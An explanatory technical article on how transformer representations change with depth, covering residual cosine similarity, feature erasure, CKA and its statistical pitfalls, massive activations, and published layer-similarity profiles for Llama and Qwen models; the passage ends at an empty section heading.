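# How transformer representations change with depth: layer similarity, feature erasure and the mid-network transition

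## What is compared when the layers of a transformer are compared?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a text and outputs, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Most large language models are transformers. A transformer consists mostly of a stack of layers that have the same design but different learned weights. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 48 layers, and its successor GPT-3 has 96. For each token in the text, a layer receives a vector (a list of numbers) and outputs a changed one.

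Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, want to know how the layers change these vectors. A quick first step is to compare vectors from different depths. If two vectors are nearly alike, the layers between them seem to have done little. If a layer adds a vector that points against what was already there, it seems to have removed something. Such comparisons have revealed regular patterns in many models, but the patterns are easy to misread, partly because the word "similarity" is used for three different measurements.

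### One token on its way through the network

Take a single token, say the name "Bob" somewhere in a sentence. The model looks it up in a table and gets a starting vector, the embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 numbers. It then goes through the layers one by one. Each layer has two parts, or sublayers: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector by itself. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the work of layer *l* in four lines:

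```
a_l     = Attention_l( Norm(h_l) )
ĥ_l     = h_l + a_l
m_l     = MLP_l( Norm(ĥ_l) )
h_(l+1) = ĥ_l + m_l
```

The layer normalises a copy of the incoming vector *h* (rescales it to a standard size) and feeds the copy to attention. It adds the attention output *a* to the original vector. It then repeats these steps with the MLP, starting from this sum, and adds the MLP output *m*. Engineers call this design pre-norm because the normalisation comes before each sublayer. The layer normalises only the copies, so the vector passed from layer to layer changes only by addition.

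The residual stream is the vector that each token position carries through the layers. A hidden state is the value of that vector at one token position after a given layer. A layer's contribution, *a* + *m*, is the hidden state after the layer minus the hidden state before it. Every hidden state is therefore the embedding plus the contributions of all the layers up to that point. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

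*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of a stream, which it describes as a communication channel. Layers read from the stream and write to it, but the stream itself does no processing. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it, which it can do only by adding the negative of what was written. Deletion may be useful because space is limited. An MLP typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one, and all of them have to share the space. The paper reports only hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space by reading information and writing its negative. A later layer's removal of a feature in this way is called feature erasure, though the term doesn't specify what counts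 as a feature.

### Features and the tools for reading them

A feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents a property of the input or upcoming output, such as the text being in French or a closing bracket being due. The property's strength is how far the hidden state extends in that direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) based this view partly on arithmetic with word vectors, where king minus man plus woman gives queen. They found "feature" hard to define and considered three working definitions without firmly committing to any.

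A stream of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model may well need more features than that. In superposition, a model stores more features than there are dimensions, so some of their directions have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, projecting the vector onto all three directions and discarding the negative results recovers its value exactly. If all three are equally active, they add up to zero, which is the same vector as when no feature is active.

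One way to find features is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that reads one chosen property from the hidden states of one layer, without changing the model. Alain and Bengio (2016) used probes on image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. A successful probe shows that the property can be read from that layer, but not that the model uses it. As Shi and colleagues point out, a poor probe score does not show that the property is missing, since a nonlinear method might still recover it.

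Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a property named beforehand. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients, and the second penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found one direction that responded mostly to apostrophes. Removing it from the stream lowered the score of the token "s" more than that of any other token. The dictionary entries are estimates of the model's features, though, and good reconstruction does not prove that they match.

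The logit lens treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) applied the output layer of GPT-2 to states from the middle of the network and got recognisable guesses at the next token, which improved with depth. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. The lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but badly for several other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, for instance, it often returns the input token in more than half of the layers.

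### Three comparisons

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. The choice of vectors matters here.

In a simplified residual stream with two dimensions, a hidden state might start at (10, 0). The first layer adds (0, 2), which makes the state (10, 2). The second layer adds (0.4, −2), which makes it (10.4, 0). We can describe what the second layer did in three ways.

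| Comparison | Vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| State with state | (10, 2) and (10.4, 0) | 0.98 |
| Contribution with the stream it enters | (0.4, −2) and (10, 2) | 0 |
| Contribution with contribution | (0.4, −2) and (0, 2) | −0.98 |

All three values are correct, but only the third shows that the second layer undid almost exactly what the first layer had done. The first value alone would suggest that the second layer does almost nothing, and the second value alone would suggest that it wrote something unrelated to what was already there.

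State similarity is high in the example because both states contain the large first coordinate, which was there before either layer did anything. Real hidden states share most of their terms in the same way. Researchers still use state similarity to look for dispensable layers. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classes a group of layers as idle because neighbouring hidden states there are more than 95% similar. But Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show that hidden states can be very similar even when no layer repeats another's work. Their index of depth equals the number of layers if all the hidden states are unrelated, and 1 if they are all alike. In an idealised stack of *L* layers, where each layer writes something unrelated to what the others write, the index is 2*L*/(*L* + 1). That is about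 1.94 for 32 layers, and it stays below 2 however many layers there are. The hidden states are alike because each layer adds its output to the same running sum.

Comparing a contribution with the stream it enters avoids some of this, because only one side of the comparison contains the accumulated sum. This measure is called residual cosine similarity, and most of the debate about erasure depends on it. Csordás and colleagues measured it in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, both for whole layers and for each sublayer. For the sublayers, they compared the attention output with the stream before it, and the MLP output with the stream after the attention output had been added. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the measurement in Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes, and Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their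 Depth Adaptively?*, tracked it on puzzles about family relations.

The remaining option is to compare the contributions of two layers directly, without the accumulated stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* for every pair of layers in models from seven families, averaging over about 100,000 tokens of text. A negative value means that one layer's contribution opposes another's, which is a narrower finding than that it opposes the accumulated stream.

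The two measures that use contributions are related by simple arithmetic. A cosine has the same sign as the dot product, which is the sum of the coordinates multiplied pair by pair. Since the stream is a sum, a contribution's dot product with the stream is its dot product with the embedding plus its dot products with every earlier contribution. In the example, the second layer's contribution has a dot product of +4 with the embedding and −4 with the first layer's contribution, so its dot product with the stream is zero. A layer's contribution can therefore largely reverse the previous one without opposing the stream as a whole. It can also oppose the stream while being at right angles to the previous contribution, if it cancels the embedding or an earlier contribution.

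### Reading the sign

Csordás and colleagues take a residual cosine similarity of zero to mean that the layer writes a new feature, a negative value to mean that it erases features, and a positive value to mean that it strengthens a feature already present. Hu and colleagues use the same interpretation. They place a model's "effective depth" at the point where the averaged similarity turns from negative to positive, and regard the layers beyond that point as adding few new features.

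This reading is well founded if all features are orthogonal. The dot product of the layer's contribution and the stream is then a sum over features, where each term is the amount of a feature already present times the amount the layer adds. The term is zero if the feature was absent before, negative if the layer subtracts from a feature that is present, and positive if the layer adds more of it.

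Even in this favourable case, the result reflects only the net effect on all features. The second layer in the example has a residual cosine similarity of exactly zero, the value for a new feature, but it wrote no new feature. If each axis is a feature, the layer removed one and slightly strengthened the other. Csordás and colleagues note a related limitation in a footnote, which is that when a layer writes new features while erasing or strengthening old ones, the new ones do not show up in the cosine.

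Their other reservation concerns superposition, which the three directions in a plane can illustrate. Suppose the stream contains only the first feature and a layer adds the second at equal strength. The cosine between the layer's contribution and the stream is −0.5, which would count as erasure even though the layer has only added a feature. Projecting the new state onto the three directions gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features can still be read, though at half strength because they overlap. In thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be far smaller, but a stream may also contain a great many features at once, and nobody can tell from the geometry alone how much of a measured negative cosine is due to overlap. It is therefore an assumption that negative similarity means erasure, and testing it takes evidence other than the cosine.

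Several patterns need explaining. In the models that Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues examined, residual cosine similarity is near zero at the start, positive for a short stretch, and then mostly negative through the rest of the first half. It turns positive abruptly, around the middle or somewhat later. In the Llama model that Csordás and colleagues studied most closely, the contributions also become much smaller relative to the stream at about the same depth. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in most of their model families partly reverse each other, while layers further apart mostly do not. And nostalgebraist noticed early on that the input token seems to vanish from the logit lens almost as soon as it enters the network.

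## How do the similarity measures work, and when do they mislead?

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths:

```
cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)
```

The division removes all information about length, so a layer that doubles a hidden state without turning it gets a state similarity of exactly 1. The cosine also changes very little at small angles. A value of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees and a value of 0.95 to 18 degrees, more than twice as much. Angular distance makes such differences easier to see:

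```
angular distance = arccos( cos(u, v) ) / π
```

It runs from 0 (same direction) through 0.5 (right angles) to 1 (opposite directions), and the two values above become 0.045 and 0.10. Unlike cosines, angles can be added to give an upper bound. The angle between the first and last vectors in a series is at most the sum of the angles between neighbours. Ten layers that each turn the hidden state by 18 degrees could therefore reverse it if they all turned it the same way. If each 18-degree turn instead came from adding a vector at right angles to all the earlier states, the first and last states would have a cosine of about 0.60 (0.95 to the tenth power). Distant layers can thus differ greatly even when neighbouring layers are very similar.

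Both measures look at one token at a time. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought into the study of neural networks in 2019, compares how two layers arrange a whole set of inputs. To compute the linear version, researchers put the hidden states of *n* tokens at one layer into the rows of a matrix *X*, and those of the same tokens at another layer into *Y*. They subtract from each column its mean and calculate

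```
CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )
```

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to get the same number. For each layer, make a table of the dot products between every pair of tokens. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each read as one long list. It is 1 if the tables agree up to a constant factor.

The two approaches ignore different things:

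| Change to all hidden states of one layer | Cosine, token by token | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Double every state | same | same |
| Add one fixed vector to every state | changes | same |
| Turn every state by 90 degrees with one common rotation | drops to 0 | same |
| Rescale each token's state by a different factor | same | changes |

Kornblith and colleagues showed that a measure that goes further and ignores every invertible linear map can't give meaningful results when the vectors have more dimensions than there are data points. With that many dimensions, some such map will carry almost any arrangement of the points into almost any other.

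Rotation may matter less inside a transformer than the table suggests, because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) trained a small image transformer on two datasets and compared every layer with the last one. After they subtracted the mean of all samples, the average cosine similarity closely followed CKA, and they concluded that there is little or no rotation between the layers. In language models, the two measures can still give different results. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), which groups similar layers to merge them, uses cosine similarity by default but switches to CKA when the cosine grouping meets a fixed criterion for degeneracy, as it did in four of thirteen models.

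### From state similarity to residual cosine similarity

Neighbouring hidden states differ by exactly one contribution, so simple algebra connects the two cosines that researchers report most often. Let *h* be the hidden state before a layer and *c* the layer's contribution. Let *r* be the relative contribution, |*c*| / |*h*|, and *t* the residual cosine similarity, cos(*h*, *c*). Then

```
h · (h + c)   = |h|² + h · c            = |h|² (1 + r t)
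|h + c|²      = |h|² + 2 h · c + |c|²   = |h|² (1 + 2 r t + r²)

cos(h, h + c) = (1 + r t) / sqrt(1 + 2 r t + r²)
```

Some values show that state similarity depends only loosely on what the layer does. The last column gives the result of the common mistake of comparing the contribution with the state after the addition.

| *r* | *t* | State similarity, cos(*h*, *h* + *c*) | cos(*c*, *h* + *c*) |
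|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The contribution opposes the stream in the first row, is at right angles to it in the second, and reinforces it in the third, yet state similarity hardly changes. When the contribution is shorter than the state, the cosine can't fall below sqrt(1 − *r*²), whatever the direction of *c*. For *r* = 0.3 this floor is 0.954. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning* calls layers idle at a threshold of 95% similarity, which any layer with a relative contribution below about 0.31 meets automatically, so this test depends almost entirely on the size of a layer's contribution.

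In the last row, state similarity misleads in the opposite direction. The layer adds a vector five times as long as the state it received and at right angles to it. State similarity drops to 0.20, which looks like a near-total replacement, but the old state is still fully present in the much longer sum.

As for the slip in the last column, the state after the addition already contains the contribution, so part of the comparison is between *c* and itself. The formula is

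```
cos(c, h + c) = (t + r) / sqrt(1 + 2 r t + r²)
```

An update at right angles to the stream scores 0.29 at *r* = 0.3, although the true value is zero. The error in the first row is worse because the sign flips, so a contribution that opposes the stream gets a positive score. This happens whenever *t* is between −*r* and 0, a range that widens as the contribution grows. Anyone who reads the sign as erasure or reinforcement therefore has to check which of the two states the calculation used.

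These formulas hold exactly for one token. Published curves are averages over many tokens, so putting the average *r* and *t* into the formula gives only an approximate state similarity.

### How much similarity arises by chance?

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. If we rotate the coordinate system so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector, scaled to length 1. The squares of its *d* coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*d*, and the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/sqrt(*d*). For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, that is 1/64, or 0.016. By this standard, a cosine of −0.05 for a single token is more than three standard deviations from zero.

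The standard is too lenient for real activations, which do not spread evenly over all directions. A common estimate of how many directions a set of vectors really uses is the participation ratio:

```
PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )
```

Here each λ is the variance along one principal component, one of a set of perpendicular directions that together account for all the variation in a dataset. The participation ratio (PR) equals *d*, the number of dimensions, if all the variances are equal, and 1 if all the variance lies along a single direction. The cosine between two unrelated vectors from the same centred collection has a standard deviation of roughly 1/sqrt(PR). If a layer with 4,096 dimensions has a PR of 25, the standard deviation is about 0.2, compared with 0.016 if all the variances were equal, so a cosine of −0.05 is unremarkable.

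Averaging over many tokens shrinks the random scatter to almost nothing, so even an average of 0.01 can differ reliably from zero, but it preserves any bias the tokens share. A better baseline keeps the real vectors and changes only how they are paired, for instance by comparing one token's contribution with another token's hidden state.

CKA can be high even for two unrelated sets of vectors. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this chance score grows with the ratio of dimensions to samples. If both sets spread evenly over *d* dimensions, the expected score for *n* samples is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 4,096 dimensions, random vectors score about 0.80 on 1,024 tokens and about 0.04 on 100,000. Real hidden states use fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but chance can still inflate a CKA score computed from a few hundred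 prompts.

The correction shuffles the rows of one matrix 200 times, which destroys any real correspondence, and recomputes the score each time. The value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed becomes the new zero. Rescaling keeps perfect agreement at 1, so a raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. Earlier work had reported the well-known result that language and vision models become more alike as they become more capable. Over 204 pairs of such models, calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of each input's *k* closest inputs that two representations have in common. For *n* inputs, the overlap expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the width of the model.

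Scores were inflated partly because researchers often reported only the best match among all pairs of layers, and models with more layers have more chances to produce a high score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers of a model and recompute the maximum after each shuffle. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses an analytical correction for the width problem alone, and its results closely match those from shuffling.

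Shuffling tests only whether two representations are related at all. Two layers of one transformer always are, because they share most of their residual stream, so nearly every pair will pass. Testing whether neighbouring layers are more alike or more opposed than the architecture already implies is harder, and requires null models built for that purpose.

### The shared mean and the outlier coordinates

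The hidden states of unrelated tokens often point in much the same direction. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles and measured the cosine similarity of each pair in four transformers with 768-dimensional hidden states. The average was 0.89 in the last layer of GPT-2 and 0.98 in layer 11 of XLNet. It was 0.10 for GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

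A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so we can measure how much each coordinate contributes to the similarity. In that layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average cosine, and in GPT-2's last layer, three contributed 97%. Timkey and van Schijndel call these rogue dimensions. They distort the differences between pairs as well as the average. When the top three coordinates were removed from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones. In layer 11 of BERT, removing one coordinate left only 5% of the variance explained. The original cosines therefore mostly reflected a few of the 700-odd coordinates.

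The models themselves depended on these coordinates much less. Setting the coordinates to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predictions.

The experiment compared different tokens within a layer, but the same arithmetic applies when comparing a layer's contribution with the residual stream it is added to. In XLNet's last layer, the largest coordinate averages 180, while the others scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose a layer added a random +1 or −1 to every coordinate of such a stream. The large coordinate would add or subtract 180 in the dot product, while the other 767 together would typically add or subtract about 21. The sign of the residual cosine similarity would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the layer wrote +1 or −1 into the large coordinate.

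Subtracting the mean removes the constant part of this problem, and it can reverse the conclusion about a layer. Take a two-dimensional stream in which the average hidden state is (10, 0) and one token has the state (10, 2). A layer adds (−1, 0) on average, and (−1, 1) to this token. The raw residual cosine similarity is −0.55, which looks like erasure. Subtracting both averages leaves (0, 2) and (0, 1), whose cosine similarity is +1. The layer reduces the component that all tokens share and strengthens the component that distinguishes this token. The centred value is more relevant to whether a layer erases information about the text, since a vector common to all tokens carries no such information.

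Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, centred the hidden states in this way when they measured similarity between adjacent layers over 10 million tokens. They say they did this because the hidden states grow with depth. Growth in length alone would not affect a cosine, so the centring actually guards against a growing shared vector. After centring, similarity between adjacent layers still increased with model size.

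Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections against human ratings of word similarity. Centring, which subtracts the mean, helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also vary enormously from token to token. Standardisation, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, improved the match with human ratings almost everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. It also removed an apparent decline in the quality of the last layers. For contributions, though, standardisation has a drawback, because it gives a coordinate that hardly varies the same weight as one that varies a lot, and the model's own computation may not weight them equally.

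CKA has centring built in, which can itself create an artefact. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) used CKA to decide which layers of a model to retrain. In RoBERTa, a model that reads a whole text at once, it took the hidden state of a special token that opens every input. This token has the same vector in every text before the first layer, so centring turns all of these vectors into zero, and the score between the first layer's input and output came out near zero on every task. The method would have ranked that layer as the most important, but the researchers left it out. Retraining with or without it changed the average result by less than 0.2 points.

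### Massive activations at the first token

Unlike rogue dimensions, which are large for most tokens, another kind of outlier affects very few tokens but reaches far greater values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in LLaMA2-7B the largest entry of a middle layer's hidden states is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. In the paper's example, at most four of some 40,000 entries are that extreme. They lie in two fixed coordinates and occur only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and remain nearly constant until layer 30.

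Entries this large almost entirely determine a hidden state's direction. The two largest average 2,557 and −1,507. In a state that contains both, they would make up more than 99.9% of the squared length even if each of the other 4,094 coordinates were as large as 1. Any two such states therefore have a cosine of almost exactly 1, whatever the text. Consistent with this, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the affected token's state keeps its direction across later layers and across different inputs. *OrthoRank* (2025) compared tokens at positions 0, 50 and 100 in five Llama models and found that the first token's state stayed similar even between distant layers.

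When Sun and colleagues set these massive values to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over many texts made no measurable difference, so they act as constants that the model needs but that carry no information about the particular text. These constants can make the residual cosine misleading. The massive values shrink again in the last few layers, and a layer can only shrink them by adding values of the opposite sign. At a token with these values, the layer's contribution may therefore point almost exactly opposite to the stream, which looks like drastic erasure but removes only a constant.

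How much this affects a published average depends on the procedure. If researchers compute a cosine for each token and then average over thousands of tokens, one or two extreme tokens barely change the result. In a ten-token prompt, the first token makes up a tenth of the average. The distortion is greatest when researchers average the vectors before computing the cosine. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, during debugging, averaging hidden states over all tokens gave almost any two words a cosine of about 1.000, even random pairs. The two affected models, Qwen2 and Phi-3, gave usable values only when the first position was left out.

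That fix doesn't work for every model. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has its massive activations at the first full stop, and they move to the start only if the text begins with the model's special start token. Sun and colleagues also found massive activations at words such as "and" and "of" in some models. Looking for unusually long hidden states is safer than dropping a fixed position.

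### How a few data points can decide CKA

Long vectors weigh even more heavily in CKA. A token's dot product with itself is its squared length, and comparing the two tables squares the entries again, so a single token's weight grows with the fourth power of its distance from the mean. An outlier token can therefore raise the score if both layers share it, or lower the score if only one layer has it.

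Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out the case where they don't. Take two identical copies of a set of *n* vectors and move one point *x* in the second copy further and further away. Linear CKA then approaches

```
( 1 / (n − 1) ) · ( |x|² / average squared length ) · sqrt(PR)
```

For a point of ordinary length among 10,000, and a participation ratio of 25, the limit is about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 points have not moved. Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on an image classifier, although they had to move a single point very far. When they moved a whole class of images, a shorter distance was enough. CKA fell towards zero, while the same linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both the original and the altered representations.

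Davari and colleagues then retrained the classifier to produce chosen CKA values while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all layers look alike, and to 85.4% when they made the layers look as different as possible. They also produced similarity maps in the shape of a carrot and a Christmas tree. Evidently, what a network does doesn't determine its CKA map. But these manipulations were deliberate, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications.

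One case that does arise without any manipulation is the block structure. In large image networks, CKA maps often show a long run of consecutive layers that all seem nearly identical, which is easy to take for a stage at which the network does very little. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks to a small group of images. Within a block, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance, and in the extreme case CKA reduces to the squared cosine between the first components of the two layers:

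```
CKA(X, Y) ≈ cos²( u_X , u_Y )
```

Here *u* lists how far each image extends along its layer's first component. Most of these values were small, but a few images had values orders of magnitude larger than the median, and the same few stood out in every layer of the block. In one network, these images all had blue backgrounds, while in an otherwise identical network with a different random start, images with white backgrounds stood out instead. Plain blue images with no object activated the first network's layers even more strongly.

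Recomputing CKA without these images removed the blocks. Dropping the top 10% was enough in all three training runs of a 164-layer network, and dropping the top 1% was enough in one. The network itself had not changed, so the blocks did not show that its layers treated most images alike. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues penalised dominant first components during training, which removed the blocks without reducing accuracy.

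They studied large networks trained on small image datasets, not language models, but massive activations could plausibly cause the same effect in those too. As a rough example, suppose the first token in a sample has a hidden state of length 3,000 that points the same way in two layers, and the other 999 tokens have hidden states of length 30. CKA between the layers will be about 0.99 or higher even if the other 999 hidden states are arranged in unrelated ways in the two layers. Since massive activations stay constant through most of the middle layers, a CKA map that includes the first token could show one large block there for this reason alone. Recomputing the map without the longest vectors would show whether they cause the block in a given model.

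No measure avoids all of these problems. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt note that widely used measures disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random initialization learn similar representations. The名 "CKA" also covers several variants, and *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) got different curves when it ran several published ones on the same artificial data. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a set of tests in which no measure consistently did best. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two representations can have the same ordering of all distances between points, and therefore the same nearest neighbours for every point, but still have a CKA below 1, because CKA also depends on the relative sizes of the distances.

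A stronger check is to change the network and see whether the apparent structure matters. *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?* (Dorszewski, Jacobsen et al., 2025) reports two blocks of similar layers in speech transformers, one covering roughly the first two-thirds to three-quarters of the layers and the other the last four or five. The blocks appeared in centred cosine similarity, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap, though less distinctly in cosine. The researchers then deleted layers without retraining. Depending on the model, they could remove 15% to 45% of the layers and keep 95% of the accuracy, as long as part of each block remained. In most models, accuracy collapsed only once a whole block was gone. Dominant data points may still have sharpened the CKA maps, but they can't explain why a network can lose part of a block but not all of it.

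## How does similarity change from the first layer to the last?

The fullest profile comes from Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta. Csordás and colleagues ran it on ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. They compared each layer's contribution with the hidden state before it, both by direction (residual cosine similarity) and by length (relative contribution), and averaged the results. They did the same for the attention and MLP sublayers separately.

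In the first layer, residual cosine similarity is near zero, so the vector the layer adds is almost orthogonal to the embedding. The similarity is mostly positive over the next few layers, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half of the network. Around the middle, it switches abruptly to positive.

Relative contribution is fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again in the last few layers. The drop is largest for attention. It occurs at about the same depth as the change of sign, but the two don't have to coincide, because a layer could write half as much as its predecessor and still point against the residual stream to the same degree.

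The stream can lengthen even in the negative phase, when layers' contributions point against it on average. Csordás and colleagues found that its length grows rapidly with depth. By the formula for |*h* + *c*|² in the previous section, a layer lengthens the stream whenever its residual cosine similarity is above −*r*/2, where *r* is its relative contribution. At *r* = 0.3, a cosine of −0.1 takes 6% off the squared length, while the contribution's own length adds 9%.

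None of these phases is easy to see in the similarity between hidden states. In the same model, hidden states at neighbouring layers have very high cosine similarity, often close to 1. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of all hidden states to point in similar directions, but it would also occur if each layer's contribution were small relative to the state it is added to.

### Other Llama and Qwen models

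The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 have the same profile, including the drop near the middle and the late rise. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, the signs follow the same order, but the relative contribution of later layers falls less, especially in the 14B model. In the 32B model, unlike the others, the early layers contribute less than the late ones. Its sign profile still resembles that of the others, so the change of sign can occur without a drop in relative contribution.

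Hu and colleagues repeated the cosine measurement on twelve Qwen 2.5 models. At each of four sizes, they tested a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They used texts from GSM8K, HellaSwag (a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday description) and AIME24 (a high-school maths contest). They report the same order of phases as in Llama.

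They also quantify the change of sign, using the average of the curves for whole layers, attention and MLP. Each cell below gives the range across the three versions of a model, with layers counted from zero.

| Model size | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16–17 | 16–20 | 16–19 | 0.61–0.75 |
| 7B | 28 | 16–17 | 11–20 | 16–18 | 0.43–0.75 |
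| 14B | 48 | 26–27 | 30–32 | 30 | 0.56–0.69 |
| 32B | 64 | 42–43 | 42–46 | 43–46 | 0.67–0.73 |

Of the 36 measurements, 35 lie between 56% and 75% of the way through the network, and the median is 65%. Hu and colleagues describe a transition near the middle layers, but in their measurements it usually comes closer to two-thirds of the way through. The exception is Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, at 43%. For the same model, the sign changes at 61% on the other two datasets, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. One possibility is that the averaged curve stays close to zero for several layers, in which case a small fluctuation could move the crossing a long way.

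Hu and colleagues conclude that the transition depth hardly depends on the task. This is roughly true, but in all four instruction-trained models the sign changes three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag. It is unclear whether this is due to the difficulty of the problems or just a different kind of text, because the change comes no later in these models on AIME24, whose contest problems are much harder than GSM8K's.

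The paper's formulas use the state before the addition, as Csordás and colleagues do, but its text describes a comparison with the "resulting" state. Using the resulting state would be the mistake discussed in the previous section, and it would move the crossing to an earlier layer.

### How much evidence is there for the sign profile?

The main profile is based on ten maths problems, and Csordás and colleagues call their work a case study whose findings might not hold for other types of model. Hu and colleagues add two more kinds of text but don't state how many prompts they averaged over. All the models in the two papers come from Meta or Alibaba, and most of the text is mathematical.

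Curth and colleagues covered more model families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, with up to 14 billion parameters. They used short puzzles in which the model has to name a relationship after reading text such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth". They generated 100 puzzles for each chain length from two to ten steps. In most models, contributions were nearly at right angles to the stream in the middle layers and then became increasingly aligned with it, while their relative size fell. In Phi-1, the cosine trend appeared to be reversed.

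This evidence supports the later part of the profile better than the earlier part. The plots omit the first quarter of the layers, where contributions are large enough to hide the differences between puzzles, so they provide no evidence about the near-zero start or the short positive phase. The long negative phase also has less support outside Llama 3.1 and Qwen than the later rise does, because "nearly at right angles" is a weaker finding than opposition.

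Training also changes the cosine. In the pretrained models, longer chains of relationships changed it only slightly, raising it in some families and lowering it in others. After Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the puzzles, the cosine was much lower for longer chains in almost all of them. They take this as a sign that the models do more new computation on harder puzzles.

All three groups used raw cosines, so a mean vector shared by all tokens could account for part of the profile. The averages also don't show whether most tokens go through the same phases. An average near zero could come from tokens that all score near zero or from a mix of strongly positive and strongly negative scores.

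### How far does each layer turn the hidden state?

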